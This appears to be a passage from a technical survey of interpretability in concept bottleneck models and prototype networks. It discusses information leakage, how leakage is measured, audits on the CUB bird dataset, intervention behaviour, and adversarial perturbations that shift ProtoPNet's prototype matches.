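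Their model was trained sequentially, whereas earlier work had attributed leakage to joint training. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with only one concept at a time and compared them with a label predictor given that concept's true value. The joint model outperformed this predictor, so they concluded that it had no concept bottleneck. The independent and sequential models performed about as well as the predictor, apparently because their concept predictors never learned from the label. The digit result shows that soft concept scores still leak information when training gives no incentive to leak. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) still credited sequential training with mitigating leakage, which is defensible only if "mitigating" means reducing leakage rather than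 preventing it.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values, labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on, and used these labels as concepts for classifying images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as odd or even. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, and a network that used the pixels directly reached 99 per cent.

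| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes/no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns is leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts. In the yes/no column, the true values carry the information, so that accuracy is not leakage under the definition above. It is a useful baseline, which accuracy figures for concept models usually lack. If a hundred meaningless yes/no concepts support 78 per cent accuracy, good accuracy through a bottleneck is weak evidence that the named concepts are the right ones.

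### When a concept is missing

Leakage is worst when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes/no concepts, in which the label is "yes" if at least two are true, and gave a jointly trained model only two of them. The two known concepts settle the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the missing one, so the best possible accuracy from their true values is 75 per cent. Mahinpei and colleagues put this ceiling at about 83 per cent, but a network that used the true values also reached only 75. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent.

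It did so by encoding the third concept in the two named scores. Each score alone predicted the missing concept at about 0.75, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the model included all three concepts, the scores predicted concepts other than their own at about 0.65, and the label predictor overstated the importance of one of the three.

One remedy is to add an unnamed score meant to capture whatever the concept list omits. This creates a side channel, through which the label predictor receives information that belongs to no named concept. In the experiment, the unnamed score did not reliably capture the missing concept. Its value on the same measure was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and in some runs it picked up information about the two named concepts instead.

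*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images through concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model learns to encode hints of spread in its tumour-grade score, a clinician who reads that score is misinformed about what the recommendation is based on.

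Some newer designs deliberately include a side channel. A concept embedding model learns two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them in proportion to the concept's score. The label predictor receives the blended lists instead of the scores. A list of 16 numbers can carry far more information about the label than a single score can. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but Parisini and colleagues argue that they do so by favouring accuracy over interpretability, so the trade-off between the two remains.

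### Measuring leakage

Accuracy is a poor indicator of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical concept and label accuracy that leaked very different amounts. In one pair, both models had perfect concept and label accuracy but responded very differently to concept interventions. The researchers therefore proposed leakage measures based on mutual information.

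The uncertainty of a quantity is called its entropy, H, and is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between two quantities, I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the digit task with all ten digits, the label (odd or even) has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning whether the digit is a 4 determines the label one time in ten. Otherwise, five odd digits and four even ones remain, so the label is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.89 bits, so the true concept "is a 4" provides 0.11 bits of information about the label.

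The leaky score in the earlier example separates the digits into the 4s, the 7s and 9s, and the other seven. The first two groups determine the label, while the last has three odd digits and four even ones. The average remaining uncertainty about the label falls to 0.69 bits. The predicted concept's yes/no accuracy is still perfect, but it now carries 0.31 bits of information about the label, nearly three times as much as the true concept.

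Concept-task leakage is this difference, divided by the entropy of the label so that it lies between 0 and 1. If ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true one and y the label, it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

which here comes to 0.20. If a predicted concept carries less information about the label than the true one, the concept predictor has learned the concept badly, and the formula returns zero.

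Inter-concept leakage applies the same idea to two different concepts, i and j. It is the amount by which their predicted scores reveal more about each other than their true values do:

max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Concepts i and j must differ because the mutual information of a quantity with itself is its entropy. If they were the same concept, both fractions would equal 1 and the result would always be zero. The measure is meant to catch what happened in Mahinpei and colleagues' data, which had the 4s and 5s removed. The true values of "is a 4" and "is a 5" never vary in that data, so they carry no information about each other, but both predicted scores followed the same direction of variation in the images.

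Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage measures on models whose independent training and yes/no concepts prevent leakage. Both measures were close to zero on every dataset tested. An earlier measure, which uses extra networks trained to predict one concept from the score of another, gave these models values similar to those of leaky models. Concept-task leakage also correlated with how much accuracy a model lost under concept interventions, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84 across eight datasets.

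### A leakage score of zero without a bottleneck

These measures estimate how much information the concept scores carry about the label, not whether the label predictor uses it. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a case in which this difference is decisive. They generated pictures of two fictional types of cartoon robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", using a known rule that determines the type from body parts such as head shape and feet. In one set-up, the concept list named only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, but the test robots had ten, so no concept could describe the foot shape of 40 per cent of the test robots.

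They trained four designs on these concepts and calculated both leakage measures.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model (a range of possible vectors per concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model gets a nearly perfect score, close to zero, because it bypasses its concepts. Until someone intervenes on a concept, it predicts the label from its encoding of the image, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the label. The figures come from a single training run, so the order of the other three designs may not hold. Another run would be unlikely to change what the near-zero score means, because the score results from the model's structure.

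The table also shows the opposite mismatch. The standard model has a positive leakage score, even though its label predictor was trained on the true concepts rather than the concept scores and so could not have learned to exploit the extra information in those scores. The leakage score is therefore a proxy. A low value counts in a model's favour only if the model predicts the label through its concepts, which a person can check from the design or by trying to reproduce the model's predictions from its concept scores alone.

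### Do the scores depend on the part they name?

A label predictor that uses only concept scores can still mislead if those scores rest on the wrong evidence. Most of the work on this problem uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 annotated attributes, such as wing colour or bill shape. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for individual concepts and found that those for wing pattern or leg colour, for example, highlighted the whole bird instead of the wing or leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps and describes models that predicted a bird's relative bill length without needing the bill to be visible.

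These maps are examples that people judged by eye, and most saliency methods fail basic tests. Experiments that alter or locate parts of the image give stronger evidence. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies. In a 2024 benchmark, Huang and colleagues checked whether the strongest response for a concept fell near the annotated part. For most concepts in standard models it did not, across eight underlying networks. Raman and colleagues masked regions of the image and found that concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the masked region was relevant.

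### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues first examined the labels. In CUB, each photograph had one annotator, who marked which attributes were present. Koh and colleagues reduced the list to 112 concepts and, to limit noise, gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. Most later work trains and tests on these species-level labels, which match the annotators' labels on only about 82 per cent of photograph-concept pairs, and on about 84 per cent of the pairs for which the annotator was certain. For example, a bird photographed from the front is labelled with its species' tail pattern even when its tail is hidden.

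A concept predictor that recorded exactly what each photograph shows would therefore have an accuracy of about 82 per cent on the species-level labels. The models in the audit reached almost 95 per cent. Most likely, they recognised the species and gave the answers typical of it, although the design was supposed to work from concepts to species. Leakage measures can miss this. A model that identified every species from the head and then reported that species' 112 standard answers would match the species-level labels exactly and have a leakage score of zero.

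Saralajew and colleagues next tested how much the concepts alone can explain by training classifiers to predict the species from the annotators' own answers for each photograph. The best classifier was 37.5 per cent accurate, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing and over 70 per cent for widely used concept models. They treat this figure as a reference, not a ceiling, because a single annotator makes mistakes and a yes/no answer discards visible differences of degree. A concept model could therefore legitimately do somewhat better, but accuracy twice as high needs an explanation.

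One possible explanation is that information bypasses the concept scores. For each model, the researchers fitted a simple classifier that predicted the species from the concept scores alone, and compared its accuracy with the model's own. With species-level labels, a concept embedding model reached 76.9 per cent and the classifier 69.7 per cent. With the annotators' labels, they reached 67.5 and 52.2 per cent. When the classifier received the model's internal vectors instead of its scores, it recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy, so the vectors held information that the scores did not. For a jointly trained standard model, the gaps were only 3.6 and 1.0 points, and part of that difference may come from how the classifier was fitted.

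The bypass explains only part of the excess, since the classifier still reached about 70 per cent from the scores alone. Saralajew and colleagues therefore looked at how information about the species gets into the scores. In a standard network, a score can depend on most or all of the photograph. They limited the area that could influence each score by using networks that process small square patches separately. They trained all of these models on concepts only, then predicted the species from the scores.

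| Area that can affect a concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Moving to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Most of the species information in the original scores therefore came from outside any one small region. Joint training raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent.

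Saralajew and colleagues interpret 43 per cent as roughly what the annotations support. The comparison is loose because the 43 per cent comes from a model trained on species-level labels, while the 37.5 per cent comes from the annotators' labels. The same restricted model reached 25 per cent when trained on the annotators' labels. They also acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the size of the visible area. The size of the drop is stronger evidence than the final figure.

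Small patches did not make the scores depend on the right parts either. In the 33-pixel model trained on species-level labels, the strongest response fell near the correct part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The head identifies the species well, so the model used it to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. With the annotators' labels, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts, but tails and legs remained below 10 per cent.

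The audit's last test blurred the part of the bird that a concept named. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area had about half that effect. Yet the predicted species changed in 19 per cent of cases. Someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. The audit covers one dataset and does not test interventions directly, so it cannot show how common these problems are elsewhere. However, that dataset, CUB, is the one the field has used most often to measure its progress.

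### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to pass yes/no answers to the label predictor instead of soft scores. In the digit task, this lowers accuracy to the 60 per cent that the concepts support, or to chance when both known digits are absent from the images. The accuracy lost there was spurious, but yes/no answers also discard legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one class of points, so being unsure was good evidence for that class. Accuracy on this dataset was 99.7 per cent with soft scores and 51.9 per cent with yes/no answers.

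They proposed a compromise called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the concept predictor many times with a random selection of its neurons switched off, turns each result into a yes/no answer, and averages the answers. If the network is confident about a concept, it gives the same answer every time, so small differences between scores disappear, while the answers for a truly doubtful concept vary. This restored accuracy to 95.2 per cent on the dataset with undecidable concepts, and accuracy stayed at chance in their own digit experiment without the two known digits. When they averaged the soft scores instead, the leakage remained. On another dataset, where the concepts were only slightly ambiguous, the compromise reached only 59.5 per cent, against 99.5 per cent for soft scores, though some of the soft scores' accuracy may have come from leakage. The average of many yes/no answers is also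 a graded number, so it could still leak, and the evidence that it does not comes from six small datasets.

Converting concept scores to yes/no answers has much less effect on CUB. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with the concept embedding model, the accuracy of predicting species from its scores fell from 52 to 39 per cent with the annotators' labels. With species-level labels it stayed near 70 per cent, because each species has a different pattern of 112 yes/no answers, which is enough to identify it.

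Designers can also try to prevent leakage during training. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ, which gives concept accuracy more weight, reduces leakage only to a minimum that depends on the type of model. Beyond a λ of about 10, label accuracy fell or leakage rose again. Concept whitening forces the internal representations of different concepts to be uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. They recommended penalising mutual information between the concepts directly if there is reason to believe that the concepts are independent. Information-bottleneck training extends this idea by penalising any information a score carries about the input beyond what it needs to predict its concept.

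No such penalty can avoid the loss of accuracy when concepts are missing. A perfect penalty would return the digit model to 60 per cent accuracy, the most its two concepts support. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argued in 2026 that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues agree, provided that someone first identifies where the extra accuracy comes from.

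The remaining option is to improve the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggested using leakage to find out when it needs improving. If soft scores predict the label much better than yes/no answers do, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and an expert can look for what is missing. This test would have flagged the digit model but not the CUB models trained on species-level labels, for which the two kinds of score performed almost equally well.

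## Does leakage make a concept model less useful to the person inspecting it?

Critics argue that leakage makes concept interventions unpredictable, hides part of the model's reasoning and lets the model take shortcuts. The digit model that gave 7s and 9s a score of 0.05 for "is a 4" illustrates the first objection. If a person corrects a 7's score to 0, the label predictor changes its answer from "odd" to "even", because the 0.05 was the only sign that the digit was odd.

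Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, disputed the objections about interventions and hidden reasoning. He accepted that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but set them aside because ordinary networks take them too. He argued that concept lists are nearly always incomplete because annotation is expensive, nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need, and models that get their concepts automatically from large pretrained models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He concluded that an accurate model must carry information its named concepts lack, and asked what form this information can take without doing harm.

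### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In both, X is the input, Y the label and C the set of true concept values. He splits the model's representation of concept i into C̄ᵢ, the part that an intervention changes, and Rᵢ, the rest. R stands for all the Rᵢ together, Ĉ for the model's full concept representations, and the subscript −i for every concept except i. I(A; B | D) is the information that A and B share beyond what D provides.

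- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The unnamed part carries everything the input reveals about the label that the true concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention changes tells the label predictor as much about the label as the true concept would.

In the task with all ten digits, the true answers to "is a 4" and "is a 5" leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd. The image removes all of that uncertainty, so sufficiency requires the unnamed part to supply the 0.8 bits. Learning whether the digit is a 4 gives someone who already knows whether it is a 5 about 0.09 bits of information about whether it is odd. Localisation therefore requires the score for "is a 4" to add that much to everything else the model has stored. If one unnamed activation encoded "odd" or "even" for every digit, sufficiency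 would hold perfectly, but localisation would fail because the score for "is a 4" would add nothing.

To encourage benign leakage, he added a term to the training objective that measures the label error after replacing every concept with its true value:

L_int = E[−log P(y | c, r(x))]

Here c is the list of true concept values, r(x) is the unnamed part for input x, and E is the average over the training examples. The term's minimum is the uncertainty about the label given C and R, which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training cannot change H(Y | C), so lowering the term means raising I(Y; R | C), which is what sufficiency means here. The derivation assumes that interventions leave R unchanged and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use its inputs.

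L_int does not enforce localisation, because the activation that encodes "odd" or "even" would reduce it to zero even if the concepts contributed nothing to the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga thought that optimising localisation directly was probably intractable and relied instead on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. Under this hypothesis, a network whose label predictor receives the true concepts during training does not need to store them again elsewhere. This seems reasonable for 200 bird species, which are hard to tell apart, but less so when the label is easier to read from the image than the concepts are.

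### The model with 500 unnamed activations

He tested the idea on the CUB bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model added 500 unnamed activations and passed all 522 values to a linear label predictor. For comparison, he trained a standard concept bottleneck model independently, which does not push the label predictor to exploit leakage.

The leaky model identified the species in 73.3 per cent of photographs, and the non-leaky model in 47.6 per cent. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with a mean ROC-AUC of 93.65 for the leaky model and 93.90 for the non-leaky one. A score of 50 is guessing, and 100 is a perfect ranking of images by whether they show the concept. The leaky model also gained more from interventions, but without L_int, models with a side channel this large hardly improved after concept corrections.

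He then compared how the two label predictors used the concepts by counting, for each species, how many of their five most heavily weighted inputs they had in common. The average was 4.31. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting values shared 4.45, which was not significantly different from 4.31, whereas a leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one. The pattern held when he varied the number of inputs compared. He asked why, if the non-leaky model counts as interpretable, a leaky model that weighs the concepts in nearly the same way should not.

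### What the heaviest weights leave out

The comparison of weights shows that L_int makes the label predictor rely on sensible concepts, but not how much of a prediction comes from the 500 unnamed activations. Suppose the five heaviest weights are 2 each and belong to named concepts with scores between 0 and 1. Together they can add at most 10 to a species' total. If the 500 unnamed activations have weights of only 0.1 but values around 1, they can add 50. The unnamed activations are also not limited to values between 0 and 1, so one that is ten times larger with a weight ten times smaller has the same effect. The debate about attention weights also showed that a weight is not very informative without the value it multiplies.

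Debot and Marra (2025) had already proposed a direct measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score, in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They run a model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel's values drawn from its average behaviour over the training data, so that those values no longer depend on the input. The score is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same. If replacing the side channel's values changes 400 of 1,000 predictions, the score is 60 per cent.

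Debot and Marra also distinguished two properties that the comparison of weights does not separate. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the step from its inputs to the label, as with a linear layer. It has representation interpretability to the extent that its predictions depend only on quantities with a human meaning. A linear layer that reads the label from one unnamed neuron has functional but no representation interpretability. Debot and Marra found that leading side-channel models trained only for accuracy had low representation interpretability, and that penalising reliance on the side channel improved it substantially. Espinosa Zarlenga called most objections about interpretability unfalsifiable because the critics had not defined the term. The score provides a definition that a model can fail to meet, but he did not report it for his own model.

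Their analysis also weakens the assumption that a model uses its side channel only for missing concepts. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts fully determine the label, but no linear layer can compute it from them, so models with linear label predictors, like his, will use their side channels to help predict it.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers another measure, which divides predictive power between the named concepts and the side channel. Suppose the concepts alone raise accuracy by 40 points above guessing, the side channel alone by 60, and both together by 70. The concepts add 40 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, an average of 25, which leaves 45 for the side channel. The concepts' share is then 25 out of 70, or 36 per cent. Randomly switching off side-channel neurons during training raised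 the concepts' share, and models trained with almost none of this fell below the threshold set for that share.

An earlier proposal, from Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, needs no new formula. They argued that correct interventions should be only one of three tests. The second test replaces a model's concept predictions with those from a randomly chosen image, and the third does the same with its unnamed values. If a model relies on its concepts, wrong ones should make its predictions worse. If the concept list is complete, scrambling the unnamed values should do little harm. The model that encodes "odd" or "even" in an unnamed activation would pass the test with correct concepts but fail the one with random concepts, because its accuracy would not drop.

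### Models can be trained to pass the intervention test

Espinosa Zarlenga regarded interventions as the test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly, but another of his experiments raises doubts about that. He chose 22 neurons near the output of an ordinary network and trained the network with L_int, overwriting those neurons with the true concept values. The network became responsive to interventions. The chosen neurons also came to predict their concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8, even though the training objective included no term for concept prediction.

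He interpreted this as evidence that L_int encourages localisation, and an ROC-AUC well above 50 supports him, although the concept labels did enter the training through the overwritten neurons. The result also shows that a network can learn to respond properly to corrected concept values even when its own values predict the concepts much less well than those of the model trained on concepts, which scored 93.65. The intervention test measures how a network responds after someone overwrites a neuron, not whether the neuron's original value explained the original prediction. The test is therefore a proxy measure, and L_int trains a model on it.

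Interventions on CUB are also unusually strong hints, because its species-level labels largely identify the species. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) reported in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a linear classifier given the true values of 22 CUB concepts identified the species 84.9 per cent of the time. Neither of the models compared above was that accurate without interventions. The non-leaky model's 47.6 per cent accuracy therefore seems to reflect errors in predicting the concepts more than concepts missing from the list. The case for extra information is stronger on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, when only 9 of its 85 concepts are available. The true values of those 9 concepts gave 76.2 per cent accuracy, while models with extra capacity reached about 92 per cent.

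### Correct corrections that do harm

A person who oversees a model with hundreds of concepts will usually correct a few and leave the rest, but L_int trains the model only for the case where every concept is correct. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, and still become much worse when someone corrects a concept. The paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, revises his earlier claim.

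Their proof uses a small example. The label is a number, Y = C + bU, where b is 3, C is a named concept, U is a relevant factor missing from the list, and both C and U are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model predicts C correctly 99 per cent of the time. Its side channel stores 0 if U equals the *predicted* concept and 1 if it doesn't, and the label predictor recovers U from that value and the predicted concept.

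Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the right answer is 1, but the model predicts 0 for the concept. The side channel then holds 0, meaning "same", so the label predictor infers that U is 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. If a person corrects the concept to 1, the side channel still holds 0, so the label predictor infers that U is also 1 and outputs 1 + 3 = 4, an error of 3. Over all inputs, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large. The two conditions therefore cannot guarantee safe interventions, but this example does not show how often trained models behave this way.

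In their experiments on CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts from the full 312. For each list, they trained models with a side channel of 32 values, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They called a correction harmful if it raised the average loss, a measure of label error, above its starting value.

Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average, so predictions got worse even when every concept was correct. With L_int, correcting them all lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2 per cent of correction orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss cut that share to 51.4 per cent and the average worst rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent throughout, although concept predictions were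 slightly less accurate than with neither term.

Even a tiny rise in loss counts as harmful in the 91.2 per cent figure, and the worst rises with L_int averaged about a quarter of the harm from full correction without L_int. The corrections were also made in random order, whereas an expert would choose which concepts to check. Still, harm increased as the concept lists became less complete, and Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leaky models for incomplete lists.

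Another remedy is to update the side channel when someone corrects a concept. Marcou and colleagues built a model that learns how its concepts vary with the unnamed values in the side channel. If an unnamed value usually rises by 0.5 when a concept's internal score rises by 1, a correction that raises the score by 4 also raises the unnamed value by 2. With 22 CUB concepts, the model reached 68.2 per cent accuracy before correction and more than 90 per cent after full correction.

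With 20 unnamed values, that model responded to corrections even without L_int. With 500, its accuracy barely changed as Marcou and colleagues corrected more concepts, although its concept predictions were about as good as before. Adding L_int restored the response. They cautioned that the learned link between concepts and unnamed values may be weak, in which case a correction would hardly change the side channel.

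### When the data shift

Leaked information can also survive an intervention and harm predictions when inputs differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) called this leakage poisoning in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. When someone corrects a concept in a standard concept bottleneck model, its score becomes 1 or 0 regardless of the image. Once every concept is corrected, the label predictor receives the same input for a clean photograph and a noisy version of it. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects one of the concept's two lists of numbers. The network computes both lists from the image, so a noisy image still produces distorted numbers after every concept is corrected.

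They tested this by adding black and white specks to the photographs. As they corrected the standard model's concepts, its accuracy on clean and noisy images converged to the same value, but the concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy ones. An expert's corrections therefore help such a model least on the images where they matter most, such as a blurred X-ray that a radiologist can still read.

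Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept lists of numbers that are the same for every image, then adds image-specific information in proportion to the model's certainty about the concept. That information is multiplied by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) its entropy in bits. The multiplier is about 0.92 at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 0.5. Among the designs that could make up for missing concepts, only MixCEM usually did at least as well on noisy images as a classifier that saw just the corrected concepts.

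MixCEM's protection is partial. With specks on 5 per cent of the pixels and a reduced concept list, its accuracy before any correction fell from 74.5 to 29.7 per cent, while the concept embedding model's fell from 74.4 to 24.1 per cent. The multiplier depends on the model being unsure about unfamiliar images, so a confidently wrong concept prediction lets the distorted information through. If the shift makes a concept unrecognisable to the expert too, the expert cannot correct it.

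Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested the objection about shortcuts, using bird photographs whose backgrounds matched the species in training but not in testing. After they corrected every concept on a reduced list, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained to expect interventions. With the full list and no corrections, a design that represents each concept the same way for every image did better than MixCEM. This supports the critics on one point, since the design that let through less image-specific information depended less on the background.

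### Explaining the bird or explaining the model

Espinosa Zarlenga mainly finds that, on data like the training data, a suitably trained leaky model can predict accurately, recognise its named concepts and improve when someone corrects them all. But the critics mainly ask whether the concept scores tell a person why the model gave a particular prediction.

He replied that a non-leaky model with an incomplete concept list cannot fully explain its predictions either. It is true that the scores cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, because the list omits some of the distinguishing features. But a person can recompute the non-leaky model's answer, right or wrong, from its 22 scores and its weights. A person cannot do this with the leaky model's 22 named scores, because 500 other values also contribute to its answer.

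His further point, that a partial explanation is still useful, is easier to accept if the user knows how partial it is. In a model with a separate side channel and a linear label predictor, a developer can add up the contributions of the named and unnamed values separately for each prediction and show both totals. A clinician could then see that the named concepts favoured one diagnosis and the unnamed values another. When the extra information is part of a score labelled "tumour grade", no such calculation can separate it from the grade.

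## Do prototype networks and people agree on what looks alike?

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored pieces of training images, called prototypes, and a person can check each comparison by looking at the two pictures. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, it doesn't need anyone to list the concepts and label them in the training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and most later prototype networks are variations on it.

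Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet as a network that classifies by resemblance, as people do. An ornithologist might justify calling a bird a clay-coloured sparrow by saying that its head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. ProtoPNet's explanations have the same form. Chen and colleagues also argued that the comparisons are part of the computation that produces the label, so the explanations should be faithful as well as plausible. The explanations work only if a high similarity score means that two image patches look alike to a person.

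### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, an image network already trained on a large collection of general photographs. The backbone turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave every class ten prototypes, or 2,000 in total for the 200 species in CUB, the bird photograph dataset used in most work on concept models.

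For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to the vector in each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score:

log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a perfect match gives 9.2. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

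The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results to get a total for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against one of that species' prototypes and the wing scored 4.392 against another. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 to the woodpecker's total.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, rewarding the network for labelling photographs correctly and for placing some part of each photograph close to a prototype of the right species and far from the prototypes of other species. After this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from any training photograph of its species, so that the prototype can be shown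 as a piece of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those that link a prototype to other species towards zero.

To show where a match occurred, Chen and colleagues stretched the 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and drew the smallest rectangle around the pixels with the top 5 per cent of values. They used the same method to choose the picture that represents each prototype. In a deep network, each cell's vector can depend on most of the image, not just the pixels beneath it as the stretched map implies. Saralajew and colleagues found this for concept scores. The rectangle may therefore enclose a wing when part of the score came from elsewhere.

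Accuracy on cropped bird photographs was close to that of the same backbones without prototypes, up to 2.9 percentage points higher with two of the six backbones and up to 3.5 points lower with the other four. The evidence for interpretability was much weaker, because Chen and colleagues deliberately did not measure it and relied on worked examples. They reported that the image parts nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and that the exceptions were usually pieces of background, which they could remove automatically.

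### Moving a head to the belly

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. They tested each direction of this assumption separately, on ProtoPNets they trained with three backbones.

To test whether high scores imply visible resemblance, they took correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the prototype's score there and raise it elsewhere. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3 per cent, which is too little for a person to notice. In their examples, a head prototype then matched the bird's belly with a high score, and the network still gave the correct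 species.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5 per cent of photographs with one backbone and 93.0 per cent with another.

Noise of this kind fools neural networks generally. The same ProtoPNets classified no test photograph correctly when the noise targeted the label, and Hoffmann and colleagues considered the result "not overly surprising". It therefore doesn't show that prototypes make a network more fragile, but it does show how the explanation can go wrong without changing the label. ProtoPNet keeps the highest score for each prototype and discards its location, so a "head" prototype matched to the belly adds as much to the species' total as an equally strong match on the head. The explanation is still faithful in one respect, because the match on the belly did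 contribute to the label. But it is no longer plausible, and a person who saw it would know that something was wrong.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried the standard defence of adding such noise to the photographs during training. The share of photographs on which a prototype could be moved fell to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent for the two backbones. This partial protection greatly reduced accuracy on clean photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent.

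### Compression that the explanation does not show

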